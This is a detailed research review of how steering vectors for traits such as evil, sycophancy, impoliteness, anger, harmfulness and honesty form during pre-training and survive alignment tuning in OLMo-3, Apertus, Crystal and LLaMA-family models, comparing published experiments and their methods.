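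After 4.2 billion tokens of pre-training, the model wrote too incoherently to yield a vector for any trait, and after 8.4 billion it still yielded no usable ones. After 12.6 billion tokens, vectors for three traits worked, raising the score for evil by 9.7 points, sycophancy by 12.1 and impoliteness by 16.9. Moskvoretskii and colleagues report this as 0.22% of pre-training, but their token counts put it closer to 0.21%.

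The output at 21 billion tokens was crude. In an unsteered continuation about Alex's business competitors, he made products that nobody else could make. With the evil vector, he decided that the only way to get rid of his competitors was to kill them, and he did. The judge scored the steered continuation 89.5 for evil and 61.6 for coherence.

After the onset, the effect of the evil vector varied between 9 and 20 points for the rest of pre-training, with no clear trend, while the impoliteness effect rose to 38 points in the finished base model. Humour was much harder to steer. Its vector first had a statistically significant effect at 29 billion tokens, of 2 points, and the effect never rose above 9. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that evil is common and simple in online text, whereas humour needs skills that the model was still acquiring.

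As controls, the researchers replaced the persona vector at five checkpoints with either a random direction or a vector made from the same continuations with shuffled labels. The real vectors had effects three to ten times as large, so it is unlikely that just any disturbance of the same size would have had the same effect.

The directions turned by roughly 70 degrees after they first worked, mostly early in training (the cosine similarity between the earliest and final vectors is about 0.3). The characters that the vectors came from changed too. In the continuations used for the evil vector, harm done for pleasure became more common as training progressed, so late vectors may encode a somewhat different idea of evil from early ones.

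Two vectors can steer the same trait despite a large angle between them, even at a single checkpoint. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted two more vectors for evil from the finished base model, one from dialogues and one from short narratives. All three vectors had cosine similarities below 0.5 with one another, yet each made the model more evil in the other two formats, raising the score by 10 to 13 points on average. The choice of judge affected the vectors far less. When a DeepSeek model replaced GPT-4.1-mini, the vectors for each trait had cosine similarities of at least 0.93 with the originals.

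If several quite different directions can all make a model more evil, successfully steering the instruct model with an early vector doesn't show that the model uses that direction itself.

### How strongly early vectors steer the instruct model

Moskvoretskii and colleagues next added each checkpoint's vectors to the final instruct model, now answering in its normal chat format. They conclude that vectors from very early checkpoints still steer the model. Their results support this for sycophancy but hardly at all for the other traits. The table shows the change in trait score, in points out of 100.

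| Source of the vector | Evil | Sycophantic | Impolite | Humorous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.6 billion tokens | +0.1 | +4.7 | +0.8 (not significant) | No vector |
| 210 billion tokens | +5.2 | +9.0 | −0.1 (not significant) | +0.2 |
| 3 trillion tokens | +4.8 | +11.1 | +6.3 | +1.3 |
| Finished base model | +11.3 | +7.1 | +9.6 | +1.2 |
| Final instruct model | +19.4 | +20.1 | +20.6 | +8.6 |

The earliest evil vector has a statistically significant effect, but it raises the score by only 0.09 points on average. Over 200 replies, that totals 18 points, less than one fairly evil reply would score. The effect is significant because the test measures how consistently the score rises across prompts, and an instruct model that almost never writes anything evil has scores that vary little at random. No impoliteness vector from before 3 trillion tokens has a significant effect.

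Sycophancy is the exception. Its earliest vector had about two-thirds of the effect of the vector from the finished base model. In a two-dimensional plot of all the vectors, sycophancy's vector moved least from its starting position. Both results fit a direction that formed early and changed little.

Vectors from the finished base model worked for all four traits, though less well than those from the instruct model. The base vector had 58% of the effect of the instruct model's own vector for evil and 35% for sycophancy. The figure for impoliteness is 47%, but this is only a rough guide because the researchers used different layers and steering strengths for the two measurements.

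The activation claim is true only if a direction survives alignment tuning, and these results suggest that one does, at least in part. They give much less support to the idea that the directions took their lasting form within the first 0.22% of training. A direction from a checkpoint at that point could make the checkpoint's own stories more evil, but it had little effect on the later model.

### Which stage of tuning weakens the vectors

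OLMo-3's developers published the models from after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues could apply the same base-model vector to each. The finished base model's vectors had these effects:

| Model steered | Evil | Sycophantic | Impolite | Humorous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | +24.0 | +9.8 | +20.0 | +6.4 |
| After DPO | +12.6 | +7.7 | +10.3 | +3.2 |
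| After reinforcement learning (final) | +11.3 | +7.1 | +9.6 | +1.2 |

The effects on evil, impoliteness and humour fell by about half at DPO. For evil and impoliteness, vectors from each of the last five checkpoints had less effect after DPO than before, so the reduction isn't specific to one vector. Reinforcement learning then made little further difference for these two traits. Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute the reduction to DPO's training signal against harmful content.

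For sycophancy, by contrast, vectors from three of the last five pre-training checkpoints worked slightly better after DPO than before it. A sycophancy vector extracted from the SFT model had an effect of 41.5 points, while one extracted from the DPO model had an effect of 26.1. DPO may therefore have weakened the tuned model's own sycophancy direction without making the model less responsive to the one from pre-training.

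New vectors also gave a misleading result for impoliteness. The vector extracted from the SFT model raised that model's impoliteness by only 2.5 points, while the base model's own vector raised the base model's by 38.1. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that SFT suppressed impoliteness, which fits the polite example answers used in this stage. But the SFT model could evidently still become rude, since the base model's vector raised its impoliteness by 20 points and one from near the end of the main pre-training stage raised it by 36. It may have been hard to extract a good impoliteness vector from the SFT model's polite replies, although the layer and steering strength differed here too.

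Impoliteness is therefore the clearest example of how alignment tuning can hide a concept without removing it. After SFT, little of the direction seemed to remain when measured with the model's own vector, but the model still responded to the base model's vector. Moskvoretskii and colleagues take their results as support for the persona selection model, the hypothesis that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters and later training selects one.

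### The same test on Apertus

In Apertus-8B, vectors from the first available checkpoint, at 210 billion tokens, already made that checkpoint more evil (by 10.9 points) and more impolite (by 22.9 points). Sycophancy also rose by 8.5 points, but the increase was not quite significant.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also steered the finished Apertus base model with vectors from earlier checkpoints, which shows how much of an early vector's effect disappeared before alignment tuning began. For evil, the vector from the checkpoint at 210 billion tokens had a non-significant effect of 2.8 points, compared with 14.0 for the final vector. The effects were 11.1 and 24.2 points for impoliteness, and 16.1 and 26.3 for sycophancy. A considerable part of the loss of effect occurred during pre-training, presumably because the directions kept changing.

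In the instruct model, sycophancy and impoliteness vectors from later checkpoints were much more effective. Sycophancy effects stayed below 9 points for vectors from the first 1.3 trillion tokens, but were between 17 and 30 points for all vectors from 2.9 trillion onwards. Impoliteness effects stayed below 10 points until 2.9 trillion tokens, when they rose to 29. In OLMo-3, the first significant impoliteness transfer came at a similar stage of pre-training.

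Evil vectors never raised the Apertus instruct model's score by more than about 9 points. The researchers used twice the steering strength for the earliest evil vectors as for the latest, so the effects are hard to compare over time. Results were also erratic across checkpoints, so the result from any single checkpoint is weak evidence of success or failure. A sycophancy vector from the checkpoint at 1.7 trillion tokens had an effect of 30.5 points, while the next one tested, from 2.1 trillion, had an effect of 0.2 points.

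### Harmfulness directions and refusal in OLMo-3

The researchers who found high probe scores for harmfulness in an untrained copy of OLMo-3 also used their directions for steering. They took the general direction from harmless to harmful prompts at six points in training and added each one to the final instruct model at layer 15. A language model then judged whether each reply was a refusal, a proper answer or incoherent. Without steering, the instruct model refused about 31% of the questions, because the set included both harmful and ordinary ones.

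Directions from the earliest checkpoints tended to make the aligned model's replies incoherent. Rescaling them to the size of the hidden states, in case they were too long, did not make them control refusals reliably. Small amounts of steering with directions from about step 100,000 onward (some 420 billion tokens) changed the refusal rate predictably and made few replies incoherent. Directions from after alignment tuning had much stronger effects, and adding even a small amount could greatly increase refusals.

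Steering towards harmfulness could make the model refuse nearly everything. Steering away from it reduced refusals only modestly, which suggests that a prompt's apparent harmfulness is one of several causes of refusal. Adding the harmfulness vector apparently makes the model treat innocent questions as harmful, and does not make its replies harmful. Refusal is mostly a product of alignment tuning, so the directions from late pre-training checkpoints probably didn't control refusal in those checkpoints. Tuning seems to have taught the model to refuse using a distinction between harmful and harmless prompts that it had already learned.

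The researchers also compared the directions themselves, which fell into three groups: one from early and middle pre-training, one from later pre-training, and one from the tuned models. Directions within a group were similar. Between neighbouring checkpoints, the directions rotated most at SFT, and DPO and reinforcement learning then changed them little. The researchers did not know how many training steps separated the base and SFT models, so the larger rotation may reflect more training between those two checkpoints than between the others.

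This rotation doesn't fit well with the view that alignment tuning only makes existing directions stronger or weaker. It is consistent with the steering results, because a direction rotated by 60 degrees still has half its length along the original one. The original vector would therefore keep some of its effect, as the late pre-training directions did, but the tuned model's own direction would work better.

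A second comparison used the directions to classify prompts at other checkpoints. Directions from steps 1,000 and 10,000 (4 and 42 billion tokens) worked throughout pre-training but were less accurate after alignment tuning. Directions from about step 80,000 (335 billion tokens) onwards worked both in later pre-training and in the tuned models. Directions from the tuned models also worked on checkpoints from about that step onwards. Superficial cues probably contributed to these scores, because the harmful and harmless test prompts came from the same two datasets as the training prompts. Still, the classification and steering experiments both indicate that a harmfulness direction that works in the instruct model forms several hundred billion tokens into training, well before alignment tuning.

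### Why onset dates run from 0.22% to 68% of training

The OLMo-3 persona vectors worked after 0.22% of pre-training, while an anger vector had no notable effect on Crystal until about 68%. These percentages exaggerate the difference because they depend on each model's total training length, which developers choose. The 12.6 billion tokens that OLMo-3 needed would be 0.9% of Crystal's training and less than 0.1% of Apertus's.

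Crystal's figure is harder to convert to tokens. 68% of its 1.4 trillion tokens is 950 billion, but *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025), another version of the Crystal paper, implies a lower figure. Each training step used 2,112 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 4.3 million tokens, and the checkpoints were 15,000 steps, or 65 billion tokens, apart. The paper lists these checkpoints at intervals of about 7%, so 100% would be about 930 billion tokens, and 68% would be 630 billion.

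The percentages may therefore cover only part of the training run. If they start after the first 345 billion tokens, when Crystal's developers changed the mixture of text, anger became steerable at about 975 billion tokens. Across all these readings, the estimates range from 630 to 975 billion.

| Result | Model | Share of training | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil, sycophancy and impoliteness vectors steer the checkpoint they came from | OLMo-3 | 0.2% | 12.6 billion |
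| A harmfulness direction predictably changes refusals in the instruct model | OLMo-3 | 7% | About 420 billion |
| An impoliteness vector has a significant effect on the instruct model | OLMo-3 | 49% | 3 trillion |
| An anger vector steers the lightly tuned checkpoint it came from | Crystal | About 68% | 630 to 975 billion |

Anger appeared in Crystal 50 to 77 times later than the first persona vectors did in OLMo-3 when measured in tokens, and about 300 times later when measured in percentages. Even the smaller gap is large, and the two experiments differ in too many ways for us to be confident in any single explanation.

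The criterion for success has the best-documented effect on when a direction appears to form during pre-training. In OLMo-3, the impoliteness vector extracted at 12.6 billion tokens steered the checkpoint it came from, but impoliteness vectors had no significant effect on the instruct model until the 3-trillion-token checkpoint. No checkpoints between 1.25 and 3 trillion tokens were tested. The trait, model family and extraction method stayed the same. Testing on the instruct model, with settings and a chat format suited to it, delayed the apparent onset by a factor of about 100 or more.

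She et al. did steer each checkpoint with its own vector, but they judged success differently from Moskvoretskii et al. Moskvoretskii et al. count any statistically significant rise on a 100-point scale, and their first effects in OLMo-3 were rises of 10 to 17 points. She et al. looked for a visible rise on a scale where 10 is an angry rant from the fully tuned CrystalChat. An effect like those in OLMo-3 might have appeared on that scale as one or two points out of ten, which is easy to miss. This is a conjecture, because nobody has scored both models' replies on the same scale.

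The light fine-tuning of Crystal's checkpoints could also have delayed the onset. OLMo-3 provides some evidence for this, since an impoliteness vector's effect fell from 38.1 points to 2.5 when it was extracted and tested on the SFT model instead of the base model. However, OLMo-3's SFT was a full tuning stage that taught the model to be polite. She et al. also extracted their vectors from prepared scenarios, so the extraction didn't depend on getting angry replies from a polite model.

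Steering strength is another strong candidate explanation. Moskvoretskii and colleagues scaled each vector to the hidden states of the model they were steering, whereas She and colleagues used the same strength throughout. Steering Crystal with scaled vectors would show how much this matters.

Scaling, however, did not make the earliest harmfulness directions usable in OLMo-3's instruct model. In Apertus, even with scaling, a steering strength that worked for the evil vector late in pre-training made the early checkpoints incoherent, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues used less than half that strength for those checkpoints. The strength at which steering makes a checkpoint incoherent evidently changes during training.

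To extract directions, Moskvoretskii and colleagues average hidden states over text in which the model expresses the trait, while She and colleagues apply PCA to hidden states at the last token of prepared prompts. Requiring the model to express the trait could only have delayed OLMo-3's onset, so it cannot explain why Crystal's came so much later. She and colleagues leave the effect of averaging on steering for future work. The tests of different story formats and judges in OLMo-3 all used variations of one method on a finished model, so they don't show how PCA would have performed on early checkpoints.

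They also steered different layers. OLMo-3's persona vectors were added at a single layer at or slightly above the middle of the network, and Crystal's anger vector at the top ten of 32 layers. In SmolLM2-1.7B, the emotion vectors were nearly parallel at the last layer but still distinct three-quarters of the way up. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* reports an average cosine similarity of 0.41 there. If Crystal's emotion vectors follow the same pattern, its top ten layers include both the region where they are distinct and the region where they are nearly parallel. But the pattern comes from one small, fully trained model, and no one has varied the layers at early checkpoints of Crystal to see whether the date changes.

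Each team found real differences between concepts within a single experiment. Humour lagged behind evil in OLMo-3, and sadness lagged behind anger in Crystal. These differences probably don't explain most of the gap between the teams' results, because impoliteness, which Moskvoretskii and colleagues define to include a hostile tone, is close to anger and was among the first traits they could steer, though neither team tested the other's concepts.

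Crystal itself may have been slow to develop steerable emotions. For much of its training, 63% of the text was code, which rarely describes angry people, so it saw less relevant text per token than a model trained mostly on prose. But She and colleagues found a similar pattern of alignment between emotion vectors and hidden states in Amber, whose training text was less than a quarter code. They did not report when Amber's emotions became steerable. Applying the OLMo-3 procedure to anger on Crystal's published checkpoints would show how much of the delay came from the model and how much from the method. If the vectors already worked at 65 billion tokens, most of the delay would come from how the original experiment measured steerability.

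## Honesty vectors from base models compared with those from instruct models

Some directions from pre-training still work after alignment tuning, though often less strongly than the tuned model's own. According to the stronger activation claim, a base model expresses its concepts poorly until tuning activates them. Dong and colleagues tested this claim on honesty by extracting vectors from base models and from the instruct models made from them, then comparing the vectors' effects on a larger base model. The instruct vectors worked better. But to make the vectors, they told each model to play an honest or dishonest person, and a base model may not follow that instruction. When other researchers used statements labelled true or false instead, vectors from base and tuned models worked about equally well.

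### Two vectors for each family of LLaMA models

Dong and colleagues tested three families of models from Meta: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and Code LLaMA, a version for programming. For each family, they made one honesty vector from the 7-billion-parameter base model and another from an instruct model of the same size. For LLaMA, the instruct model was Vicuna. They then transplanted each vector into the family's 13-billion-parameter base model and measured that model's MC1 score, the share of TruthfulQA questions on which it gives the true option the highest probability.

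| Base model steered (13 billion parameters) | No vector | Vector from 7B base model | Vector from 7B instruct model | Base gain as a share of instruct gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 | 17.9% | 25.1% | 36.5% | 39% |
| Code LLaMA | 17.3% | 27.2% | 32.9% | 63% |
| LLaMA | 19.0% | 25.2% | 30.8% | 53% |

In LLaMA 2, the base vector added 7.2 percentage points and the instruct vector added 18.6, so the base vector had 39% of the instruct vector's effect. Across the three families, the base vectors had about half the effect of the instruct vectors on average. The instruct vectors added 5.6 to 11.4 points more than the base vectors. With 817 questions, even the smallest of these differences is about two and a half times the standard error of a difference between two such scores, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

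With the instruct vectors, two of the steered base models scored almost exactly the same as the 13-billion-parameter instruct models in their families, which score 36.8% for LLaMA 2 and 32.9% for Code LLaMA. In the LLaMA family, the instruct model Vicuna still scored higher than the steered base model, at 36.7% to 30.8%. Steering did not change the base models' weights, so their later layers must already have been able to turn such a vector into better choices. This is the best evidence in the experiment that tuning draws on something a base model already has.

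The map between models probably doesn't explain why the instruct vectors performed better. Dong and colleagues fitted every map on the hidden states of base models, so the instruct vectors went through maps made for slightly different models. If that mattered, it should have made the instruct vectors perform worse.

### From a stronger vector to an activated concept

Dong and colleagues state their conclusion in a few sentences. Spelled out, the argument seems to need four premises:

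1. A vector from a base model makes another model more accurate, so the base model has the concept of honesty.
2. A vector extracted in the same way from the instruct model improves accuracy more.
3. The two source models differ only in alignment tuning, so tuning caused the difference.
4. The effect of a vector on another model shows how well the vector's source expresses the concept.

The source models differ only in tuning, but tuning teaches a model many things, including how to follow instructions, take turns in a conversation and write in a particular tone. Any of these could alter an honesty vector without making honesty itself more active.

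The weakest assumption is that a vector's effect measures expression, meaning what a model does without steering. The vector records how far a model's hidden states move when one word in an instruction changes from "dishonest" to "honest". A model might answer honestly by default even if that change barely moves its hidden states, or repeat misconceptions without steering even if the change moves them a lot.

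The length of a vector also affects how strongly it steers. Suppose the instruct model gives the vector (4, 3), which has a length of 5, and the base model gives (1.6, 1.2), which has a length of 2. Both vectors point in the same direction, so their cosine similarity is 1. For toxicity, Dong and colleagues searched for the best steering strength between 0.3 and 1.5. If they used the same range for honesty, the base vector could shift a hidden state by at most 3, and the instruct vector by at most 7.5. The base vector would look weaker even though rescaling would make the two identical. Dong and colleagues don't compare the vectors' lengths or directions.

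If a base model's honesty vector is short because the model expresses honesty weakly, then the model is responding weakly to an instruction about honesty, and it might respond just as weakly to any other instruction.

### Whether a base model plays a dishonest person

An instruct model told to pretend that it is dishonest prepares to give a false answer. A base model might instead continue with another question, or with an answer from someone unrelated to the role. The base model's hidden states would still differ between "honest" and "dishonest" because the words are different, but that difference might have little to do with how the model will answer.

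The prompt's layout may make this worse. The published template puts the instruction to pretend in the user's turn and the TruthfulQA question after it, where the model's reply would normally begin. An instruct model has learned what the two turns are for, but a base model may not have.

Dong and colleagues have some evidence on how base models treat such instructions, though they report it for another purpose. As a baseline, they instructed the larger base models directly, for example by telling them not to lie:

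| Base model | MC1 without the instruction | MC1 with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2, 13B | 17.9% | 15.9% |
| Code LLaMA, 13B | 17.3% | 18.5% |
| LLaMA, 13B | 19.0% | 17.3% |
| LLaMA 2, 70B | 22.1% | 19.0% |
| Code LLaMA, 70B | 19.6% | 17.6% |
| LLaMA, 65B | 17.4% | 17.7% |

With instructions, scores fell by 1.2 points on average. Base models of this generation apparently ignore many kinds of instructions, so the drop may not mean that they had no usable concept of honesty. When Dong and colleagues used instructions to reduce toxic replies, the base models still produced them 78% to 92% of the time, compared with 79% to 92% before.

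This baseline is inconclusive because it covers none of the 7-billion-parameter models that supplied the vectors and doesn't include an instruction to be dishonest. The base vectors also had some effect, so the 7-billion-parameter base models may have responded slightly to the role.

Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, found the pattern one would expect if instruction-following matters, but for explaining by analogy, a concept unrelated to honesty. Xu extracted a vector for this concept from each model in seven pairs of base and instruct models. The positive prompts asked for an explanation "using an analogy", and the negative ones asked for a technical explanation. Xu then added each model's vector while it answered prompts that didn't ask for an analogy. Another language model rated the replies from 1 to 5 for analogy quality, fluency and instruction-following, and Xu combined the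 ratings in a harmonic mean.

At their best settings, the Gemma-2 base models scored between 1.4 and 1.9, and their instruct versions between 3.5 and 3.9. The Qwen-2.5 base models scored between 2.6 and 3.1, close to the 3.1 to 3.2 of their instruct versions. Xu attributes this difference between the two families to their pre-training data, which included instruction data for Qwen-2.5 but not for Gemma-2. The vectors' directions are consistent with this explanation, since the cosine similarity between base and instruct analogy vectors was 0.94 to 0.97 in Qwen but only 0.37 to 0.66 in Gemma.

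Xu concludes that every base model has the analogy direction and that exposure to instructions makes it usable. But Gemma's low scores partly reflect how Xu calculated them. Its base models got only about 1.2 for following instructions under all conditions. Even with perfect ratings of 5 for analogy and fluency, a model's harmonic mean would then be

3 / (1/1.2 + 1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 2.4

A base model could therefore produce excellent analogies and still score far below an instruct model. Xu also compares the models' steered scores rather than how much steering improved each model's score, so Qwen's base models might score high because they already write good explanations without steering.

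To avoid this problem, Xu also measured how much steering changed next-token probabilities, a measure that doesn't depend on whether the reply follows instructions. The change was 0.094 at the best layer of the instruct version of Gemma-2-9B and never above 0.018 in the base model. However, the vector still came from instructions that the base model may have ignored. The measure is also hard to interpret, because Xu takes the small change in Gemma's base model as a sign that the direction is disconnected from the output, but takes an even smaller change (0.004) in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen instruct model as a sign that the connection already exists.

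Xu argues that the Qwen results rule out instruction-following ability as the explanation for steerability, because Qwen's base models can follow instructions and their steerability still tracks their pre-training data. But the model families trained on more instructions also follow them better, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the training data from that of instruction-following ability. Xu acknowledges that the Gemma results can't separate them either.

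The same difficulty affects any comparison between honesty and emotion in the paper by Dong and colleagues, who tested formation only on emotions and activation only on honesty. The prompts also differed. The emotion prompts were unfinished sentences, which suit a base model, and the emotion vectors worked without any alignment tuning. Honesty may have seemed to need activation because it is more abstract, or because only the honesty vector depended on an instruction.

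A researcher could extract honesty vectors from stories about honest and dishonest characters, as Moskvoretskii and colleagues did for other traits. If the base model's vector then worked as well as the instruct model's, the original gap came from the instruction.

### Scores near chance and the missing random vector

Without steering, the base models score below the roughly 22% expected from guessing because they tend to choose popular misconceptions. A vector that only made their choices more random would therefore raise their scores towards 22% without making them more honest.

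Such scrambling could account for a large part of the base vectors' effect. Measured from 22% instead of from the unsteered scores, the gains are much smaller:

| Family | Base vector, above chance | Instruct vector, above chance | Base as a share of instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 | 3.1 points | 14.5 points | 21% |
| Code LLaMA | 5.2 points | 10.9 points | 48% |
| LLaMA | 3.2 points | 8.8 points | 36% |

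The base vectors still do better than guessing, but in LLaMA 2 and LLaMA by only about two standard errors. This weakens the evidence that the base models had a concept of honesty at all, but not the evidence that the instruct vectors were better, because scrambling alone could not have taken a model to 36.5%.

The obvious control is a random vector of the same length, added at the same layers. Dong and colleagues report no such test. Xu ran one on the instruct version of Gemma-2-9B, where random vectors left the score at about 3.22 while the analogy vector raised it to 3.94. But that score does not start below chance, so the result is weak evidence of what a random vector would do to MC1. Another useful control would be a vector for an unrelated role, such as a cheerful or gloomy person. It would show whether any change of character makes the model less likely to choose folklore answers.

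### Vectors from general facts

Dong and colleagues used the TruthfulQA questions both to extract the honesty vectors and to test them. They did not use the answers for extraction, so the vectors contain no information about which options are true. The vectors could still be specialised for misleading questions. At the end of such a question, an honest speaker is often about to contradict a popular belief, so a vector extracted there may capture readiness to contradict.

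Dong and colleagues also made an honesty vector from general facts. It avoids this problem, but they tested it only in the LLaMA 2 family. Both vectors below come from the 7-billion-parameter instruct model.

| LLaMA 2 model steered | No vector | Vector from TruthfulQA questions | Vector from general facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B base | 17.9% | 36.5% | 21.8% |
| 70B base | 22.1% | 33.9% | 25.1% |
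| 7B instruct | 31.2% | 36.1% | 36.8% |
| 13B instruct | 36.8% | 39.1% | 40.6% |
| 70B instruct | 30.2% | 30.5% | 32.9% |

In the 13-billion-parameter base model, the gain shrank from 18.6 points to 3.9, which left the model at about chance. A vector from the 13-billion-parameter instruct model did little better, reaching 22.6%. In the instruct models, though, the vector from general facts worked slightly better than the one from test questions, so it evidently contained something useful, even though it helped the base models little.

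These results make the main experiment harder to interpret. About four-fifths of the instruct vector's effect on the 13-billion-parameter base model depended on extracting the vector from the test questions. Dong and colleagues don't report a base-model vector extracted from general facts, so they never repeated the comparison between base and instruct vectors on other data. The instruct vector extracted from general facts adds only 3.9 points, so a base vector would have little room to do worse.

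### The same vectors in instruct models

The activation argument also predicts that the instruct vector should usually win when the steered model is itself an instruct model. An appendix to the paper gives the scores:

| Instruct model steered | No vector | 7B base vector | 7B instruct vector | Same-size base vector | Same-size instruct vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2, 7B | 31.2% | 31.8% | 36.1% | | |
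| Code LLaMA, 7B | 29.3% | 31.6% | 29.0% | | |
| Vicuna, 7B | 30.3% | 36.4% | 29.6% | | |
| LLaMA 2, 13B | 36.8% | 34.3% | 39.1% | 34.3% | 29.8% |
| Code LLaMA, 13B | 32.9% | 34.3% | 38.3% | 33.2% | 29.4% |
| Vicuna, 13B | 36.7% | 34.8% | 38.8% | 26.3% | 23.5% |
| LLaMA 2, 70B | 30.2% | 35.3% | 30.5% | 25.7% | 27.8% |
| Code LLaMA, 70B | 23.7% | 31.0% | 34.1% | 27.5% | 24.8% |

This gives 13 direct comparisons between a base vector and an instruct vector of the same origin. The base vector did better in seven. In the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, the base vector added 6.1 points, while Vicuna's own vector lowered the score slightly. All three 13-billion-parameter models became less accurate when steered with their own honesty vectors, by as much as 13.2 points in Vicuna. Perhaps these models were already far along the honesty direction, and pushing them further reduced their accuracy.

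A vector from an instruct model is not always better than one from a base model, even for steering a base model. When Dong and colleagues steered the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, it scored 23.3% with a vector from the Vicuna of the same size and 25.2% with one from the 7-billion-parameter base model.

The tuning method also affects how much a vector raises the score. Dong and colleagues steered LLaMA-7B, which scores 17.6% without steering, with vectors from three tuned versions of LLaMA 2-7B. The vectors from LLaMA 2-chat and Vicuna-v1.5 each raised the score to 25.1%, and the one from Tulu 2, which was trained with DPO, raised it to 30.2%. This gap of about five points is nearly as large as the gap between base and instruct vectors in the Code LLaMA and LLaMA families. Vectors from the instruct versions of Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B did worse, at 21.4% and 23.4%. Dong and colleagues attribute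 this to those models being pre-trained on much more text, which would make their hidden states less like LLaMA's.

So the instruct vector's advantage is clear in one setting, with vectors from 7-billion-parameter models in 13-billion-parameter base models, and inconsistent elsewhere.

### Truth directions before and after tuning

Labelled statements avoid the role-prompt problem. A sentence such as "The city of Kozhikode is in India" contains no instruction to follow, so a weaker vector from a base model can't be explained by poor instruction-following. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses such statements to compare base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. It includes models tuned only with supervised fine-tuning, although the Mistral one performed too close to chance to be useful in the probe experiment.

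The study used statements from six datasets about cities, Spanish words, inventors, animals, chemical elements and general science. It computed the truth direction as the usual difference of averages, at layer 12 in Llama and layer 13 in Mistral. To check that the direction was not specific to one topic, the study computed it from five datasets and tested it on the sixth. The directions from the base, SFT and instruct versions of Llama had high cosine similarities.

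Du and colleagues then used each direction as a probe and for steering. In the steering experiment, a prompt gives four examples of statements with the labels "TRUE" or "FALSE", then a new statement for the model to label. Adding the truth direction should make the model call a false statement true, and subtracting it should do the reverse. If P is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" for false statements, and P' is the same quantity after steering, the effect is

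(P' − P) / (1 − P)

For example, steering that moves the difference from −0.9 to 0.7 has an effect of 1.6/1.9, or 0.84. An effect of 1 would mean that the model became certain of the wrong label. Averaged over the six datasets, the results in the instruct models are:

| Measure | Instruct model's own direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, probe accuracy | 92.7% | 93.2% |
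| Llama-3.1-8B, steering effect | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Mistral-7B, probe accuracy | 87.2% | 89.0% |
| Mistral-7B, steering effect | 0.73 | 0.74 |

The base model's direction worked at least as well as the instruct model's own. Results on individual datasets were similar, with steering effects differing by at most 0.04. This is strong evidence that pre-training formed the direction and that tuning left it nearly unchanged.

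Not every direction transfers this well. Du and colleagues applied much the same method to refusal, extracting a direction from harmful and harmless requests. The Llama instruct model refused all of a sample of harmless requests when they added its own refusal direction, but only 8% when they added the base model's. The refusal directions of the base and tuned models had very low cosine similarity. So the method can detect a large change from tuning, but it found almost no change for truth.

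The truth direction from each base model had a slightly larger average effect in the instruct model than in the base model itself (0.78 versus 0.74 for Llama, and 0.74 versus 0.66 for Mistral). This is a small sign of something like activation, but the instruct models might also be better at the labelling task, since a model that uses the two labels more reliably can switch between them more completely.

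In another experiment, Du and colleagues took the hidden states that one model computed for a true statement and inserted them into another model as it processed a false one, to see whether the second model would label the false statement true. This almost always worked when the hidden states came from the base model and went into the tuned model, but often failed in the other direction. This suggests that the tuned models could still use the base models' representations of facts and had also developed new ones that the base models could not use.

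These experiments use simple statements about cities and elements, so they can't separate truth from belief, and no speaker is lying or playing a role. The steering experiment also changes only a single word, much as the emotion vectors changed the label of a scene. The paper gives conflicting accounts of how the truth direction was extracted. The main text describes prompts with four labelled examples, in which the model is about to output "TRUE" or "FALSE", while an appendix says that the models saw the statements alone. If the main text is right, the direction may partly represent the upcoming label.

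### Why a pre-training vector was enough in AmberChat

The results of Qian and colleagues' AmberChat experiment are consistent with Du and colleagues' findings but seem to conflict with those of Dong and colleagues. A vector from halfway through Amber's pre-training made AmberChat about as truthful as AmberChat's own vector did, even though the halfway checkpoint had less training than a finished base model.

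The two experiments differ in both the examples and the model steered:

| Examples used to make the vector | Effect on a base model | Effect on a tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Role prompts | Instruct vector better in all three families (Dong and colleagues) | Base vector better in 7 of 13 comparisons (Dong and colleagues) |
| Labelled answers or statements | No steering comparison | About equal (Qian and colleagues; Du and colleagues) |

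The choice of labels probably explains part of the disagreement. Qian and colleagues used true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions, so the Amber checkpoint only had to represent the answers differently, without playing a role. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (April 2026) gives direct evidence that instructions affect the direction found. It compares probes trained on plain statements with probes trained on the same statements after an instruction to judge whether they are correct. In the early and middle layers, the two kinds of probe had low cosine similarity, and for simple factual statements they were almost at right angles. Probes trained with differently worded instructions agreed closely with one another. A role prompt and a set of labelled answers may therefore give quite different vectors even in the same model.

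Results from Dong and colleagues indicate that the steered model also matters. When they kept the role prompts and changed only the model that received the vectors, the instruct vectors no longer had a consistent advantage.

One possible reason is that an instruct model's honesty vector partly captures how the model usually answers questions. An instruct model told to be honest can answer much as it usually does, whereas one told to play a dishonest role behaves differently. Subtracting the dishonest case from the honest one would then leave a component that points towards an assistant's careful, corrective answers. This component would help a base model a lot because base models don't usually answer this way, while AmberChat and other tuned models already do. This would also explain why vectors from general facts did so little for base models, since a model that has just read a fact isn't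 about to answer a question. If this conjecture is right, the instruct vector's advantage comes as much from how tuned models answer questions as from honesty.

The experiments differ in other ways that could have contributed. Qian and colleagues needed no map, and they scored answers AmberChat wrote itself rather than its choice among fixed options.

### Newer models on the same benchmark

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, come closest to repeating the comparison with newer models, though they read the concept from hidden states instead of steering with it. They tested the base versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B on 400 TruthfulQA questions with four options each, so guessing would score 25%. For each of 50 labelled questions, they took the hidden state after the correct answer and subtracted the average for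 the incorrect answers. They averaged these differences to get a correctness direction, then answered new questions by picking the option whose hidden state lay furthest along it.

| Source of the answers | Four base models | Their instruct versions |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own choices | 28–29% | 34–43% |
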